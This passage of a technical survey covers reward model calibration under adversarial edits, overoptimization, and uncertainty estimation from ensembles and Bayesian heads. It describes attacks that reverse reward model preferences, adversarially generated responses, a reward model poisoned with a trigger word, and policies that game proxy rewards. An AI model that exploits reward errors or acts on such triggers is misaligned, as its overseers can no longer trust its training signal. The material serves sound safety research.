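A reward model that ranks only 40% of a set of preference pairs correctly has an ECE of at least 0.10 on that set, however small its margins. If it ranks 60% correctly, it could be perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident, and we can tell which only from its margins.

Margins also determine how much damage each mistake does. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs of responses with a confidence of 0.9 on each and gets 90 right. Edits to 30 of those 90 pairs then reverse its preference in all 30. After the edits, the model could give the wrong response a probability of 0.55, which is close to even, or 0.9, the same confidence as before.

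| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 30 reversals at 0.55 | 60% | 0.195 | 0.178 |
| 30 reversals at 0.9 | 60% | 0.300 | 0.330 |

These two outcomes would get the same score on a benchmark that reports only accuracy. A developer who sends every pair with confidence below 0.6 to a human annotator would catch all 30 near-ties and none of the confident reversals.

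The near-ties raise ECE to 0.195, even though their predictions are close to 0.5, because all 30 are wrong. The problem is more extreme in a study that keeps only successful attacks. Accuracy on those pairs is zero by construction, so ECE equals the average confidence, which can't be lower than 0.5. Measuring calibration under attack therefore requires including the failed attacks.

### Edits that shouldn't change a preference

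*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations are trivial, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others imitate typing errors or paraphrase both responses. Most of the 28 alterations change both responses in the same way, so the preference label is more likely to stay correct than it is with random word changes.

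Ten of the top reward models on RewardBench were tested on altered versions of its examples, and models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. One alteration exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had been relying partly on the box.

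Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the difference between its scores for a response and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way, and each cell gives accuracy before and after the alterations.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
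| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the accuracy drops smaller, even for alterations quite unlike paraphrasing. But it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, and on the altered pairs in the safety category.

The main measure here is whether the reward model still ranks the preferred response higher. By the bound above, the cases with accuracy below 50% prove overconfidence, but the figures in the table are all above 50% and are compatible with either calibrated or overconfident probabilities. *RM-Bench* (2024) evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat random guessing when a response's style pointed towards the wrong answer. This result is also compatible with either, but a calibrated model would have margins close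 to zero on such pairs.

### Searching for a reversal

The alterations in *reWordBench* are the same for every reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searched for edits that reverse a particular model's preference, starting only from pairs that the model had judged correctly. It used two main kinds of edit:

- Notes. The researchers added a warning to the better response (for example, that it may be harmful or misleading) and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of notes and stopped at the first that reversed the preference.
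- Rewrites. They found the five words or word fragments in each response that most affected the score, had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times or until the preference reversed.

Across four reward models and two datasets, notes reversed 24% to 99% of the correct preferences, and rewrites reversed 28% to 64%. For a recent Skywork model based on Llama 3.1, notes reversed 36% of the correct preferences on harmlessness pairs and 85% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Beaver-7B, a reward model trained specifically for safety, did worse on the harmlessness pairs, where notes reversed 76%.

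The reversals caused by the notes may not all be mistakes. The paper assumes that people would still prefer the same response because its substance hasn't changed, but some might reasonably mark down a good answer that ends with a strange warning. The rewrites avoid this objection if GPT-4o preserved the meaning.

The Skywork model was right on 61.9% of the harmlessness pairs before any edits. If the pairs it already had wrong stayed wrong, the notes lowered its accuracy to about 40%, which by the accuracy bound implies an ECE of at least 0.10. The same calculation for Beaver-7B gives an accuracy of 13% and an ECE of at least 0.37. These are worst-case figures because the search picks the most damaging of up to five pairs of notes for each example.

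On TruthfulQA, the bound applies even without any edits. The Skywork model was right on only 28.4% of those pairs and Beaver-7B on 14.4%, so their ECEs must have been at least 0.22 and 0.36. Labeling errors could account for part of this. The researchers counted a generated answer as wrong if its automatically measured similarity to the reference answer was too low, which can exclude correct answers that are phrased differently.

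The true calibration error could be close to these minimums or far above them. Both searches stop as soon as the preference reverses, which tends to produce pairs with nearly equal scores, at least for the gradual rewrites. The paper plots the score differences for one reward model, but only for pairs whose preference reversed.

A third kind of edit, adding a single trigger word to the prompt, needed no search. One of the four reward models was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were deliberately poisoned so that this word would invert its preferences. The word reversed 92.5% of the model's correct preferences on harmlessness pairs and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The insensitivity to prompts that LeVine and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of reward models.

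### Reading the edits from the reward model's features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also shows that a reward model's internal features can reveal an edit that its score does not. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's hidden states as a much longer list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. They then trained a small classifier to tell edited pairs from unedited ones.

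For the Skywork Llama model on harmlessness pairs, the classifier recognised rewritten pairs with 94.6% accuracy when it used the sparse features. When it used the original hidden states, averaged over the response, its accuracy was 50.9%, no better than guessing. The sparse features are computed from the same hidden states, so those states contained the information, but averaging them directly seems to have obscured it.

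This is OOD detection rather than calibration, since the classifier doesn't change the preference probability. The classifier also learns from examples of the edits it has to detect. The paper reports that the classifier's advantage over the original hidden states persisted on notes with new wording and on rewrites by a different language model, but both still closely resemble the training examples.

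The researchers also used the sparse features to train a correction to the score. On pairs that the notes had reversed, the correction restored the Skywork model's original preference 81.3% of the time, while 96.1% of the model's correct preferences on unedited pairs stayed correct. On rewritten pairs, it restored only 20.5%. A correction for notes is much easier to learn because notes add the same few phrases every time, while rewrites spread small changes over the whole response.

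### Responses that state their own confidence

One shortcut involves the confidence stated in a response, rather than the reward model's own confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favour responses that claim to be certain. They added a line to RewardBench responses stating a random confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and included an instruction explaining the scale.

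When the two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number, whether the responses were good or bad. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models chose the worse response much more often than before.

A stated confidence can be a legitimate reason to prefer a response. A person might well prefer a right answer with a 9 to the same answer with a 2, but a 9 makes a wrong answer more misleading. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones should therefore assign a preference probability near 0.5 when two responses differ only in stated confidence. Leng and colleagues report preference counts but not probabilities, so how strong the bias is in terms of calibration is unknown.

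Their fix fine-tunes the reward model on pairs of responses that differ only in stated confidence. The higher confidence is preferred when the response is good, and the lower when it is bad. They call the result a "calibrated" reward model, but "calibrated" refers to which stated confidences it rewards, not to its preference probabilities. The ECEs in the paper are for the language models trained with the reward models. On a multiple-choice commonsense test, the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence was 0.173 after training with the ordinary reward model and 0.121 with the adjusted one, at nearly the same accuracy.

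Leng and colleagues attribute language models' overconfidence after reinforcement learning to bias in the reward model. Their results only partly support this. For Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model lowered the ECE of stated confidence on most of their tests, probably because it often raised accuracy.

### Training reward models on adversarial responses

Editing an existing response limits how strange the result can be. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, removed this limit by training a language model to write adversarial responses from scratch. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂, and rewards the attacker for

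r₁(x,y) − λ r₂(x,y), provided that r₁(x,y) is above the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt

with λ typically above 1. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target scores well and the second model scores very badly.

In one experiment, the attacks targeted 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model, which supplied the gold reward. An attack counted as a strict success if the target's score was above average while the gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On test prompts, every Adv-RM attack succeeded by this standard. Ordinary optimization against the target succeeded 1.3% of the time, even when run for three times as many steps as produced the best policy. Two older methods that swap words or change the style never succeeded.

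Adv-RM also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three large reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to responses without any punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. At least for these models, some partly nonsensical responses do outscore sensible ones, a question the word-change experiment left open.

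To repair the target reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the adversarial responses with ordinary responses that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary ones as preferred. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. They didn't ask people to check the labels, reasoning that the attacks nearly always succeed. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before they began to exploit the reward model's errors.

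The method can only find errors that the two reward models don't share. If both give a bad response a high score, the attacker gets little reward for writing it, and the response never enters the new training data.

Bukharin and colleagues also checked whether the difference between the two models was correlated with quality. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. The second figure is less general than it looks, because the attacker had searched for responses with a large difference. The target's scores were also similar in both sets, so much of the correlation may mean that r₂ was right about the responses that r₁ had misjudged.

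The attack's success rate counts wrong rankings whether the margin is 0.1 or 10, so it does not measure how confident the model is in its errors. If the attack fails after retraining, that does not show that the new model's probabilities are calibrated either. The added pairs all have clear-cut labels, and training on them makes the reward model very confident that one kind of response is bad. That confidence is appropriate for responses without punctuation, but the training might also make the model more confident about ordinary close calls. A reliability check on held-out pairs could test this.

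## How does optimizing a policy change the inputs a reward model sees?

Optimizing a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. This change is policy-induced shift. It differs from blur or translation because its direction depends on the reward model's errors. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary responses and badly wrong about those a trained policy produces. In experiments, the gap between scores and true quality widens as optimization continues, but researchers have rarely measured calibration during this process.

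### How optimization favours overestimates

Blurring photographs, translating text and changing words at random are all done without regard to which inputs the model gets wrong. These changes can cause mistakes, but they don't favour mistakes that raise the score over mistakes that lower it.

Optimizing a policy against a reward model favors responses that the model overrates. Suppose ten responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model independently overrates or underrates each by one point with equal probability. Its errors average zero, but best-of-10 sampling picks an overrated response 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

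Reinforcement learning has the same tendency, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard objective for a policy π:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The constant β sets the price of moving. If training found the exact optimum, the resulting policy would be

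π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

This policy writes the same responses as the reference policy but in different proportions. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt, and the reward model is right about two of them but gives a score of 4 to a strange response that is worth 0:

| Response | Score | True quality | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
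|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Detailed | 2 | 2 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Strange | 4 | 0 | 1% | 15% | 72% |
| Average score | | | 1.12 | 1.63 | 3.28 |
| Average true quality | | | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

Under the reference policy, the error raises the average score by only 0.04. At β = 0.5, the error raises it by 2.88, and the policy is much worse than before.

An error of e points multiplies a response's weight by exp(e/β). At β = 0.5, overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by 7.4, and underrating it by one point divides its weight by the same factor.

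Best-of-n is the simpler case because it involves no training. It can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for best-of-100.

### Why average calibration error hides the risk

Suppose a developer converts each score into the probability that the response beats a typical response to the same prompt. The probabilities are right for 99% of the reference policy's responses. For the 1% with the highest scores, they are too high by 0.3, say 0.95 instead of 0.65. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, which would normally be considered excellent.

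Best-of-100 picks a response from that top 1% whenever at least one of its 100 draws falls there, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. The same error then adds 0.63 × 0.3 = 0.19 to the average overestimate.

| Responses drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking from the top 1% | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 0.19 |
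| 1,000 | 5.9 | above 99.9% | 0.30 |

The reward model is the same in every row.

Looking at the top bin separately would help, but a test set of 1,000 responses has only about ten in it. If the true rate is 0.65, the standard error of the observed rate is then 0.15, so even an error of 0.3 would be only two standard errors. The same problem arises for any large n, because best-of-n picks from the top 1/n of responses about 63% of the time. A developer who checks the top 1% carefully and then uses best-of-10,000 will mostly get responses from the top 0.01%.

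### When would selection cause no overestimate?

Selection doesn't have to produce overestimates. The exact optimum and best-of-n both change how common a response is according to its score alone, which leads to a precise condition. Take a single prompt x:

1. All responses with the same score s get the same weight, exp(s/β) up to a constant. Their proportions relative to each other therefore stay as they were under the reference policy.
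2. The distribution of true quality among responses with score s is then also unchanged. Call its average m(x,s).
3. The new policy's average quality is the average of m(x,s) over the scores it now obtains. If m(x,s) = s at every score level, this equals its average score.

The argument also applies to best-of-n sampling that breaks ties at random. So if expected quality equals the score at every score level on every prompt, this kind of selection, however strong, does not make the score overestimate quality on average. In the table of three responses, that equality fails only at a score of 4, where m is 0.

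(Because of the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, the comparison makes sense only after shifting each prompt's scores so that their average under the reference policy matches the average quality.)

A reward model that is calibrated on average across prompts can become miscalibrated when the policy is optimized. Suppose responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B, and the reference policy writes them equally often on both. A score of 2 is then accurate on average across the two prompts. But if 2 is the highest score available on A, while many responses to B score 4, strong optimization will produce 2s on A and 4s on B. The remaining 2s will all come from A, where a score of 2 overestimates average quality.

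A stronger condition covers policies that don't select by score alone. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) considers a reward model whose score for each response is its expected true reward given all the preference data. Any policy that chooses responses using only the data and the prompt then has an average true reward equal to its average score. Such a policy can't exploit the remaining errors because the data don't show where they are. The result holds on average over the true rewards consistent with the data, so it depends on the right initial assumptions about those rewards.

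### The optimizer's curse

When the condition fails, the result is what the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Someone who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

If ten options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 options it is 2.5 points too high.

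The estimates in this example are unbiased, meaning that the average estimate for an option of a given quality equals that quality. Safe selection requires a different property, that the average quality of options with a given estimate equals that estimate. Of the two, only this second property still holds after options are selected by their estimates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the relation between score and quality for a simple case. If quality q is normally distributed with mean μ, and the score adds independent normal noise with mean zero, then

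E[q | score = s] = μ + (s − μ) × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(noise))

With μ = 0 and equal variances, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Shrinking every score halfway towards the mean removes the disappointment, because each adjusted score then equals the response's expected quality.

With best-of-n, the developer then gets the same response and a more accurate estimate of its quality. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the reference.

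Expected quality always rises with the score in this simple case, so this kind of noise can waste optimization but can't make the policy worse. The policy can get worse only if the reward model is wrong about high scores in particular.

### Why reward models miss the condition in practice

Training data are sparsest at high scores. A dataset of 30,000 pairs from the reference policy contains 60,000 responses, of which only about six are in the top 0.01%. Best-of-10,000 sampling usually selects a response from that top 0.01%.

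The way people collect the data can make the shortage worse. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and choose the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The resulting data had plenty of examples of what to avoid but few good replies to a harmful request late in a conversation. Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the range found in the preference data, while their helpfulness scores were still within the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

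Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee that individual scores are right. Suppose a reward model overrates every response with a table in it by two points. When both responses in a pair have tables, the error cancels and the preference probability is correct. A test set where most pairs have tables in both responses or in neither would show almost no miscalibration, but a policy that learns to add tables would still gain the full two points.

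Large margins cause a related problem, as Bai and colleagues point out. If response A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 points more than C, both margins can be calibrated, with people preferring the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. The 4-point margin between A and C then implies that people prefer A 98% of the time, which can be wrong even if the two smaller margins are calibrated. If people actually preferred A 95% of the time, the margin should be 2.9. The comparison between an optimized policy and the reference policy depends on such large margins, which are rare among pairs from the reference policy alone.

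Finally, real training doesn't find the exact optimum. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses with a score of 3 are careful answers with a quality of 3.5, and half are padded answers with a quality of 2.5. Their average quality is 3, so the reward model is perfectly calibrated at that score before training. Exact reweighting would keep the even split. But padding may be easier to learn, and a trained policy might produce nine padded answers for every careful one, which would lower the average quality at a score of 3 to 2.6. If careful answers were easier to learn, the average could instead rise above 3.

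### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues ran the standard experiment on overoptimization, which is optimizing a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising or falls. Having people judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

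The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

(The square root is natural because a small change in the policy raises the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to its square. The second formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

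Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still made accurate predictions.

The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold reward first rises, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about best-of-148, and the gain is 1. Lowering b to 0.2 moves the peak to 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400, and raises the gain to 1.25. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models allowed more optimization before the gold reward peaked and produced better policies. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, and the improvement came from the decrease in b.

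More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for the smaller policy.

A single question gives an idea of how the bad responses look. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy's best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado stirring up winds full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold reward −0.34. (Individual questions are noisy. For this one, the best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55.)

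Best-of-n only reweights the reference policy's responses by score, so drawing more of them can lower average quality only if quality falls somewhere as the score rises. The fall under best-of-n therefore implies that the reference policy could already produce the responses the proxy overrated, but too rarely to affect an average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to patterns that hold in the training data and fail beyond it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

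The experiment also partly tests calibration. Because the gold model's labels recorded only which response it preferred, not by how much, the proxies' margins were miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on validation pairs, which amounts to temperature scaling. The proxy scores still rose well above the gold reward. Correcting the overall size of the margins on ordinary pairs therefore did not make the high scores accurate, as one would expect from the tail example.

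### Different ways of optimizing

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Some changes to a policy, such as a different choice of words, can raise the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

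Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, adding one raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold reward, so in their setting the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Overoptimization remained after correcting for response length.

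Aouad and colleagues tested exact reweighting, which avoids the effects of an imperfect training process. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and used scores from proxy reward models either to pick the best of n or to reweight the whole pool by exp(r/β). The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They studied how the peak gain in gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

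For both methods, the peak rose roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. (A curve in log M itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model, though the data favoured the square root for the two larger proxies.)

Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then no policy can gain more than

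σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term limits even a perfect reward model. The other term limits what the data can support, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. In the experiments, M went from 600 to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but it raises √(log M) by only 40%. It also justifies only about 6 more nats of KL divergence, since log 500 is 6.2. Beyond that point, further optimization mostly follows the proxy's errors.

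### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

A developer working with human preferences doesn't have a larger model to supply gold rewards. Bai and colleagues tried a check that doesn't need one, similar to a train–test split. They divided their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one, the train model, and also scored them with the other, the test model.

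The train and test reward models agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples their scores diverged, with the train model scoring the policy higher. Larger reward models were more robust, but the scores eventually diverged for all seven policy sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The divergence is direct evidence of selection for errors. Both models learned from the same kind of data, so once their average scores are aligned, neither should score a fixed set of responses systematically higher than the other. Bai and colleagues aligned the averages by subtracting each model's mean score on a held-out set. The policy's responses scored higher on the train model because training had favoured responses that this model overrated.

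The gap probably understates the true overestimate because it leaves out errors that both models share. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors make the experiment inconclusive. Although a widening gap is a clear warning, the scores can still be wrong when the gap is small.

### What happens from one checkpoint to the next?

The most direct test would be to sample from a policy at successive points in training, have people compare the samples, and calculate the reward model's ECE at each point. No experiment in this section does exactly this. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues track average rewards, which show overestimation but not the accuracy of individual preference probabilities.

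Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a policy from different stages of training, then converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They compared these with the ratings predicted from the reward model's average scores. A one-point advantage in score corresponds to 174 Elo points, or a 73% chance of being preferred. The ratings predicted from the reward model's scores were significantly too high.

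Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy was trained and tested on different kinds of conversations. During training, it wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the snapshots wrote every reply. Using the reward model's scores on the test conversations removed a significant part of the discrepancy, but not all of it.

Bai and colleagues also recalculated the ratings from the reward model's choices instead of its scores, and this made little difference. But counting choices exaggerates small advantages. A perfectly calibrated reward model that gives one snapshot a 60% chance of winning every comparison will choose it 100% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show whether the rankings or the size of the margins were at fault.

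Dai, Chen and colleagues measured a proxy reward model's accuracy on responses a policy produced during reinforcement learning (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 2025). They paired each response with the initial policy's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model scored the same response higher.

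They also trained a model to predict the next token in the proxy's training data, and used it to sort the responses by whether they resembled that data. They called a response "unsupported" if it contained any token to which this model gave essentially no probability. The unsupported share grew as the policy's training went on.

| Training run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
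|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on the ordinary test set. It was much less accurate on one other kind of response, and training made that kind more common.

These figures are all above 50%, so they don't prove overconfidence by themselves. A calibrated proxy that was right 58% of the time would have a margin of only about 0.3 between each unsupported response and the initial policy's response. The policy's proxy scores rose throughout ordinary training while the initial policy stayed the same, so the margins were probably larger than that and the proxy was probably overconfident. Further doubt comes from the gold model, which is also a neural network trained on a fixed set of preferences and may be unreliable on the same strange responses.

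## Do ensembles and Bayesian heads report high uncertainty where a reward model is wrong?

Uncertainty estimates for reward models tend to be higher where the scores are less accurate, but the relation can be weak. In one direct test on ordinary summaries, an ensemble's disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in its error. Disagreement also can't measure error that all the members share, and neither can any other statistic computed from their scores.

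### How each estimate is made

The common methods produce several plausible scores for the same response, or model a distribution of such scores, and use the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They differ in how much of the network varies from one score to the next. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs by number of parameters. In the table, M is the number of parameters in the language model, L the number in a scoring head and A the number in an adapter.

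| Design | Parameters for k members | What can differ between members |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | k(M + L) | Every weight |
| Several heads on one network | M + kL | How each head weighs the shared features |
| Several adapters on one network | M + kL + kA | The heads, and small changes to the features |

An ensemble of five separate reward models, each built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, has 35 billion parameters. If the five members share one language model and have separate heads of 4,096 weights each, the total is barely more than 7 billion. If they share the language model but have separate adapters of 20 million parameters each, the total is 7.1 billion.

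Separately trained ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same preference data, so they can make the same mistake even if all their weights differ. If annotators favoured long answers regardless of content, every member will probably learn to favour them too.

Several heads on one network also share its features, so any feature collapse affects them all. *RewardUQ* keeps its heads from becoming identical by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. The heads move towards agreement on features that the data constrain well, but stay near their different starting weights, and so disagree, on features that the data constrain poorly.

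Zhang and colleagues found that training adapters alone worked poorly when the underlying network had never learned from preferences. They therefore trained one shared network on part of the preference data and fitted the separate adapters on the rest, so every ensemble member starts with any mistakes the shared network learned.

Dropout needs only one trained network. *RewardUQ* applies it to the final features, so the spread of the scores shows how much the score depends on particular features. If many features encode the same mistake, switching off a few of them barely changes the score.

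A Bayesian linear head computes its uncertainty from a formula instead of a set of sampled scores. If z is the vector of features for a response, the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ and z⁻ the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I the identity matrix and λ a constant that sets the uncertainty before any data. (The full formula gives more weight to pairs that the model finds hard to decide. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation.)

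Suppose there are only two features, length and number of citations, and λ is 1. In each of 99 training pairs, the responses differ by one unit of length and have the same number of citations. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with one unit of length and no citations has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with zero length and one citation has an uncertainty of 1. The uncertainty is lower for length because the training pairs differ in length but not in citations.

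The uncertainty formula doesn't depend on whether the model learned to treat length correctly. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every training pair would reverse all the model's preferences but leave every uncertainty unchanged.

The formula also has a version of the arbitrary-constant problem. Features that describe the prompt are nearly the same for both responses, so they nearly cancel in z⁺ − z⁻ and the data barely constrain their weights. These features can make the uncertainty of a single response large without affecting any comparison. Replacing z with the difference between two responses' features avoids this problem, because the formula then gives the uncertainty of the margin.

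### Testing an ensemble against a known answer

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree more where the reward model is wrong. They trained ensembles on people's comparisons of short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model (417 million parameters in the main experiments) with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and they trained the whole network. For each member, they randomly gave every training pair a weight of 2 or 0, so that each member learned from a different half of the data.

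The reward models' preference probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models, so a developer who checked only calibration would have found no problem.

Gleave and Irving first used the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label. At each step they drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and revealed the label for the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for choosing the comparison: the lowest confidence, the most variation in probability across ensemble members, and the highest reward predicted by a randomly picked member. Over five training seeds, none of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random.

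Choosing the pairs with the lowest confidence favours those on which people disagree. Choosing by variance between ensemble members did no better, although it is supposed to avoid favouring such pairs by isolating epistemic uncertainty.

Bad uncertainty estimates could explain this failure, but so could the rules for using them, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. To check the estimates, Gleave and Irving needed to know the error on each pair, so they trained one model, the oracle, on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs with these labels, and measured how far each prediction was from the oracle's.

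The rank correlation between the members' variance and this error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution once converted to a suitable scale, a developer who checks the more uncertain half of the pairs would find about 58% of the larger half of the errors with three members and 62% with 42. Checking a random half of the pairs would find 50%.

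The set-up favoured the ensemble in some ways. The members learned from labels drawn from the oracle's own probabilities, and the summaries in the main tests came from the same source as the training data. No policy was searching for summaries that the members overrated. But judging short summaries is a narrow task, and Gleave and Irving warn that results could differ in open-ended conversation.

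### Are the members too alike?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poor because all the ensemble members came from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because it keeps a network close to what it learned in pretraining. But members that stay close to the same network also stay close to each other, so they may agree even on inputs where none of their scores is well founded. Gleave and Irving propose pretraining several language models separately, even if each has to be smaller, but they did not test this.

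Other results fit this explanation. Christiano and colleagues (2017) also chose comparisons by ensemble variance, for simulated robots and Atari games, and Gleave and Irving report that this helped in about three quarters of those tasks. Most earlier successes with ensembles involved networks trained from scratch. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* finds that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs, and that the pretraining seed heavily influences the policies trained on them. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning lacks this source of disagreement.

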